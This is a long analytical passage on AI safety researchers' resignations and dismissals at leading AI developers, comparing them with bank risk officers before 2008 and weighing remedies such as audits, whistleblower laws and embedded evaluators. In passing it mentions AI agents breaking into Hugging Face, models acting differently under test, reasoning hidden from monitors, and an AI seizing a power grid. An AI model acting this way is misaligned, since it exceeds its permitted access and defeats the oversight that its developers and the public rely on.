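Many people leave AI companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* names ten other prominent people who left OpenAI in 2026, seven of whom worked in areas such as sales, marketing, robotics or research. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, joined a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. A rising number of safety departures therefore means little unless safety staff leave at a higher rate than their colleagues, and nobody has published the figures needed to compare the two rates.

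Resignations in protest are more informative, because the people who resign explain their reasons and usually give up well-paid work. Robinson left OpenAI in autumn 2026 and wrote that its "culture is broken". He argued that AI companies need layers of backup like those in nuclear power plants, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe. News outlets disagree about his title but agree that he worked on the reports in which OpenAI publishes its safety tests. He criticized how the company works, and is not reported to have said that executives suppressed a particular warning.

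Anthropic has lost people in the same way. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February that researchers responsible for safeguards at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week. In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned because he did not want to take part in a race to build AI that improves itself. He objected to the direction of the whole industry, so his departure is poor evidence of how Anthropic treats internal objections.

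At Google DeepMind, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels resigned over safety in the same month. Chughtai warned that AI might be advancing faster than alignment research (Kanchwala, 2026, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*). Alex Turner, who had worked on safety there for more than two years, left in June because Google had agreed to let the American military use its models on classified networks. He said senior managers had earlier insisted that it would not.

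In Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, other researchers who left over the military contracts say that Google can see little of how its models are used on those networks and has no clear right to stop a particular use. If they are right, Google has given up some of the authority its safety staff would need. A Google spokesperson said the company reviews such contracts against its AI principles and has channels for employees to raise concerns without retaliation, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. About 600 employees signed a petition against classified military work in April, but the contracts went ahead.

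### The researchers OpenAI fired

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in separate 2 p.m. meetings. All three had worked on preserving people's ability to monitor AI models. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets researchers look for signs of bad intentions. Some possible new designs might be more capable but would do more of this reasoning internally, where nobody can read it.

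In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had proposed that companies agree not to use designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni says he discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was helping METR investigate the Hugging Face breach, and had complained internally that METR's investigators would not get enough access. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

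OpenAI started a leak investigation after The Information, a technology news site, published an article on 1 September about Astra's design. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, whom the staff suspected of being the source. Greenblatt denies being the source, and the three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

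OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its research leaders also said that there was a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and that the company does not fire people for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI has not said publicly what the breach was.

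The researchers' accounts cast doubt on this explanation. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. A spokeswoman then said the access itself had not been a problem. All three say they never received a written explanation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

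Some evidence also supports OpenAI's side. The design of its models is among its most valuable secrets, and Anthropic refuses to share such details even with the evaluators it has invited in. OpenAI had also tolerated blunt public criticism from these people. Balesni had posted that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone, and Korbak that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but happy that he was allowed to say so. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz, who is skeptical of the company, accepts that it may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish more. The public facts fit a serious breach of security, a pretext, or a real but minor breach that OpenAI would have forgiven in someone less troublesome.

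The last possibility resembles an earlier case, in which OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He had also sent the board a memo raising concerns about the company's security. According to the commentary *openai 8 the right to warn*, he says OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. If his account is accurate, the case is stronger evidence of retaliation than the three dismissals in 2026, because OpenAI itself linked his firing to the memo.

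OpenAI also fired a senior safety executive in early 2026 after she opposed its plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. The company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The timing alone doesn't show which account is right. Her objection was about the product's effect on users rather than a catastrophic risk.

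Whatever the real reason for the October dismissals, they may discourage other staff from raising safety concerns. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models and set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI's research leaders agreed that developers should preserve the ability to monitor models and said they were completing contracts with outside evaluators. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Before the dismissals, by Wang's count, 1,386 people had signed a petition asking the American government to slow AI development. She guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of the staff at the leading developers.

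## How far does the experience of banks apply to AI developers?

AI safety teams face most of the pressures that weakened banks' risk officers before 2008. Two of these pressures are probably stronger at AI developers, because the dangers are harder to measure and most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. But safety staff can find new jobs easily, often speak in public, and work for founders who say they also worry about the dangers. The banks' experience therefore helps explain how a safety team might lose influence, but it is a poor basis for estimating how likely that is.

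### Who makes the comparison

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and cites the government supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, calls the comparison with banks apt in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* ("AI companies need close supervision"), because both industries change quickly and affect the whole economy. He wants a new government agency to do the supervising.

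INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, also urges technology regulators to learn from finance and avoid relying too much on self-regulation. In a speech about AI in finance, the OCC (2024) recalled how banks had raced for revenue from derivatives before 2008 with a "we'll deal with it later" attitude to controls. It was warning about firms that adopt AI too fast, but developers can also make the mistake of leaving controls until later.

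An article on interest.co.nz praises bank regulation but concedes that none of the tools introduced after the crisis translates directly to AI. The most important tool, according to the article, requires large banks to hold enough shareholders' money and long-term debt to absorb their own losses. Extra capital would not help much if thieves copied a dangerous model. This is a good objection to copying capital rules, but it matters less for the treatment of people who object to risks, since executives in any industry can ignore or dismiss them.

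### Rare disasters and poor measurements

A run of trouble-free releases is weak evidence that an AI developer manages risk well, just as a few profitable years are weak evidence that a trading desk does. The releases may be even weaker evidence, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

AI developers have near misses, which UBS largely lacked because its AAA securities hardly moved in price before they collapsed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they did little economic damage. Amodei argues that more capable agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe, and that every developer should act as if the breach had been its own. Such an incident gives safety staff concrete evidence to cite, as ten days of small losses did at Goldman Sachs. But executives could instead conclude that these incidents never do much harm.

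Testers can run an AI model thousands of times in simulated situations, whereas nobody could rerun the American housing market. But the model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, a difficulty that banks did not have when assessing mortgages.

Dangers are also harder to measure at AI developers than at banks. A bank can at least cap a position's face value. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is the amount of computation used to train it, which California and the European Union use to help decide which models their rules cover. But a model trained with better methods can be more dangerous than an older one that needed more computation.

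Developers therefore rely mostly on tests that sort models into a few levels of danger. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), at the London School of Economics, argues that the AAA rating contributed to the 2008 crisis by putting very different risks in one category. A safety framework could similarly hide large differences between models at the same level.

All this puts safety staff at a disadvantage in arguments with a product team, which can point to revenue while they have only a disputed test result. But better measurements helped banks less than one might expect. UBS's precise VaR figures reassured people who should have worried. A developer that knows its tests are poor may be more careful than a bank that trusted its models.

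### Rewards and rivals

UBS's traders earned bonuses on the profit booked on the first day of a trade. AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, whose value depends on the company's performance over several years, so their employees have more to lose from a disaster than those traders did. This is only a modest protection, since senior managers at Lehman and Bear Stearns owned large stakes in their firms and took the risks anyway.

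Shares also create a conflict of interest that banks can largely avoid by paying risk officers a flat salary. Safety researchers who hold shares gain from launches they may have to oppose. In the model by Landier and colleagues, a risk manager who receives part of the gains from risky trades approves more of the bad ones.

AI developers could make enormous sums of money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, claiming a potential market of $30 trillion and reporting its second straight profitable quarter. He doubts that governments should let such companies police themselves, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

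Competition hurts cautious AI developers much as it hurt cautious banks. But AI executives can also argue that if they hold back, a careless company or an authoritarian government might build the most powerful systems first. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull its competitors towards safer practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race too.

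Whoever is right, this argument weakens the position of safety staff. An AI executive can overrule them and say that doing so makes the world safer, whereas a bank executive who overruled a risk officer had to maintain that the profit justified the risk.

Anthropic's experience in November 2026 suggests that a developer can afford a short delay. Amodei announced in a post, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), that the company was putting off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its shares rose 5% that day, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) ("Fear of losing control"). One day's trading is weak evidence, and Anthropic had released two models earlier that month, so investors may have expected the delay to cost it almost nothing.

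### Who would be harmed, and who could step in

UBS's write-downs hurt its own shareholders, so a risk officer there could argue that caution was in the bank's interest. An AI safety team often can't make that argument, because the developer would pay for only part of the damage a release might cause. Suppose a release would earn a developer $500 million and has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, of which the developer would pay a tenth. The developer's expected cost is $200 million, so the release looks profitable. But the expected cost to everyone is $2 billion, four times what the developer would earn.

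More than any other, this difference limits how far the banking evidence applies. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with strong risk functions had better share returns in the crisis, but a strong safety team might protect the public at shareholders' expense. Having the safety team report to the board would not solve this, because directors who put shareholders first could hear the team's full objection to a release and still approve it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. This gives safety staff a better argument, but the directors still make the decision.

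Governments often appoint a supervisor when a company's risks fall on outsiders. Hughes explains that America's bank supervisors place teams inside commercial banks to meet staff and read internal documents, and can force the banks to correct faults. No American agency has comparable authority over AI developers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). AI legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats may revive it when they take control of Congress in January, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). The European Commission gained the power to enforce rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026.

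Safety staff in America therefore have no outside supervisor to go to when their warnings are ignored. Ronald Cathcart took his warnings to Washington Mutual's supervisor, but the supervisor saved neither his job nor the bank. Hughes concedes that bank supervisors have sometimes spotted dangers without acting on them, and that banks can put pressure on them. So safety staff lose less by having no supervisor than they would if bank supervisors had a better record.

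### Advantages that risk officers lacked

Risk officers could rarely show that their work made a trade more profitable. By contrast, research that makes an AI model follow instructions reliably also makes the model easier to sell, and Amodei wants companies to compete on safety. This should protect the budgets of researchers who make models more reliable. It helps much less with tests for rare dangers, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, because most customers will never notice whether developers run them.

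The overlap also makes it easy to count product work as safety work. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* published an estimate from the business intelligence firm Glass.ai that Anthropic had 119 safety staff. Anthropic replied that the figure was much too low because safety was part of all its key teams. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it unless Anthropic gives its own figure and explains whom it counts as safety staff.

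AI researchers can also speak out sooner than most of the banks' risk officers did. HBOS's settlement required Paul Moore to stay silent, and Washington Mutual's risk officers testified in public only after the bank failed. AI researchers have resigned publicly while their employers were still developing the models that worried them, and their skills are in demand.

Amodei thinks this mobility also affects companies that researchers choose not to join. When recruits pick Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about their reason. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that some candidates name a practice mainly to seem like a good fit for Anthropic.

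Resignations have a drawback, though. HBOS lost its three most senior risk staff within about a year, and its risk function became weaker. A researcher who leaves an AI developer cannot examine its next model, and the replacement may be less willing to object. Safety staff may have more influence while their employer fears losing them than after they have gone.

The last difference is that AI founders warn about their own products. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit", and Sam Altman agreed in September 2026 that developers needed to pace their work. Safety staff can quote such statements to executives who want to hurry. But UBS's board also believed in caution, and that did not restrain the bank's CDO desk. Founders who fear AI may also decide that it is safest for their own company to lead.

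A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its caution than its founder's statements. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. UBS also turned down some profitable business, so sacrifices in one area do not guarantee caution in another.

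### Remedies borrowed from finance

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* argues that AI safety practices have developed in isolation and use new names, such as "red-teaming", for what other industries call risk assessment. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has tried to adapt two of the older practices.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) addresses the problem that it is often unclear who is responsible for an AI system's risks. If a developer copied the banks' three lines, its research and product teams would take the place of the trading desks, and a separate safety team would take the place of the risk function. Schuett focuses more on harm to society than on risks to the company, so this version suits AI better than the banks' own would. The scheme would make it less likely that a danger is no team's responsibility,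 as UBS's total CDO position was. It wouldn't stop executives from overruling anyone, and both UBS and Lehman had all three lines.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) focuses on the third line. Because auditors answer to the board, executives would find it harder to hide a weak safety process. Schuett admits that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that much depends on whether individual auditors can recognize bad practice. Even good auditors, like those at UBS who warned about AAA-rated tranches, need someone to act on their findings.

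*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers practical choices such as how much technical information auditors should see, how often they should audit, and whether they should be employees or outsiders. Outsiders are usually more independent, but showing them company secrets carries a greater risk of leaks. The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers shows why a developer would need clear rules on what its staff may tell an auditor.

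The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to a rule about a CRO. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Developers that sign agree to state who oversees, manages and monitors a model's most serious risks, and who checks that the process works. One way to comply is to give the monitoring to a senior executive who is not also responsible for research or product development. OpenAI signed, but its vice president of research and safety is in charge of both, so it would have to give the monitoring to a different executive to comply this way. Signatories also agree to provide enough staff, money and computing power, which addresses understaffing, but the Code sets no amounts.

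Since January 2026, California has barred developers of the most advanced AI models from dismissing or otherwise punishing employees who assess or manage critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Employees can report to the authorities or to managers inside the company. They do not have to show that anyone broke the law, so the rule protects a kind of warning that American whistleblower law mostly did not protect at banks. If the report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A rule like this might have helped Paul Moore, whose employer said it dismissed him because of a restructuring.

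But the California law doesn't require anyone to act on the warning. It may not cover a tester who wants two more weeks to finish a test, because an unfinished test rarely proves a specific danger. It also doesn't list outside researchers among the people an employee may report to, so it offers little protection to someone dismissed for talking to them.

Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers. An outside audit can uncover a warning that executives suppressed, if the auditor can read internal objections and interview the people who raised them. It is much less useful if the company chooses a friendly auditor or limits what the auditor may examine. HBOS, for example, hired KPMG, its own auditor, to investigate Moore's complaint. Audits also usually take place after the decision, so they may expose an overruled objection too late to stop a release.

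The White House accord of September 2026 combines several of these ideas on one page. Six companies agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks those controls and gets faults fixed, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from both. This would mainly prevent executives from keeping bad news from directors. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a company can choose the ones that suit it. None of the four layers protects the head of the internal team from dismissal, and a company can ignore the team without breaking any law.

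Embedded evaluators would make it harder for a developer to withhold information. Amodei writes that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Bank supervisors have a legal right to be on site, but a developer that has invited evaluators can ask them to leave.

Congress is considering a bill, the Frontier Act, that would make the largest developers hire federally approved evaluators. Hughes objects that companies would still choose who checks them, as banks did when they paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities. He would instead use public supervisors and move the senior ones between companies every three years, so that they don't grow too close to any one company. He also suggests stress tests in which a company must show that its staff could override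 or shut down an AI system that had taken control of a power grid or payment system. The company would not see the scenario beforehand.

Only a power to block a release would deal directly with executives who hear a warning and go ahead anyway. Amodei's November proposals include independent tests that would let the government block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams. A fixed wait would give safety staff time for testing without having to win an argument for it. Critics quoted in the same article consider the proposals too weak, and two members of Congress want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

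### Signs an outsider could check

| Sign | What to look for | Is it public in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Vacant posts | How long a senior safety post stays empty | Partly, through announcements and press reports |
| Changed thresholds | Whether a company loosens a rule once a model has reached it | Mostly, because companies publish their safety frameworks |
| Time for testing | Days between testers receiving the final model and its release | Rarely, apart from leaks |
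| Control over the safety head | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss this person | Mostly not |
| Recorded refusals | How often safety staff object, and what executives then do | No |

Changed thresholds are the easiest to check. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require developers to publish their safety frameworks. California also requires large developers to explain major changes within 30 days. So anyone could compare Anthropic's old pledge to pause with the version that replaced it. The timing of a change is harder to establish. Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumption about deposits after breaking a risk limit, which made the change look suspicious. To spot a similar sequence at an AI developer, an outsider would need to know both when the company first saw the test results and when it changed the rule.

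Staff numbers are a poor measure of how well a company is protected. Glass.ai counted 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or a little over 3%. The first three companies said the estimate was too low but gave no figures. Risk professionals made up less than 2% of Lehman's staff, so by this measure the AI developers are better protected than Lehman was. But the two counts cover different kinds of work, and Lehman's problem was not a shortage of risk officers.

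Pay may become easier to check now that Anthropic is a listed company and has to publish what it pays its top executives. If the safety head is never among them, that will be modest evidence of low rank, as it was for banks' CROs. The pay disclosures won't show who can dismiss the safety head, but a company could state that in its framework.

The Next Web suggests watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or somebody else discovers it. Announcing it would be a useful sign of openness, but a company can announce every pause and still overrule its safety team in private.

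Refusals would be the most informative sign, and developers could publish them without revealing secrets about their models. Anthropic's reports run to several hundred pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). A company could report each year how many times its safety staff asked for a delay or a stronger safeguard, and how often executives agreed. Embedded evaluators could check these numbers against internal records.

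Suppose a company reported that its safety staff objected to three of its twelve launches and that executives accepted two of the objections. Outsiders could then ask who rejected the third, and why. A report of no objections would be harder to interpret, because staff stay quiet both when launches are safe and when they are afraid to speak. An evaluator would have to interview them privately to find out which.
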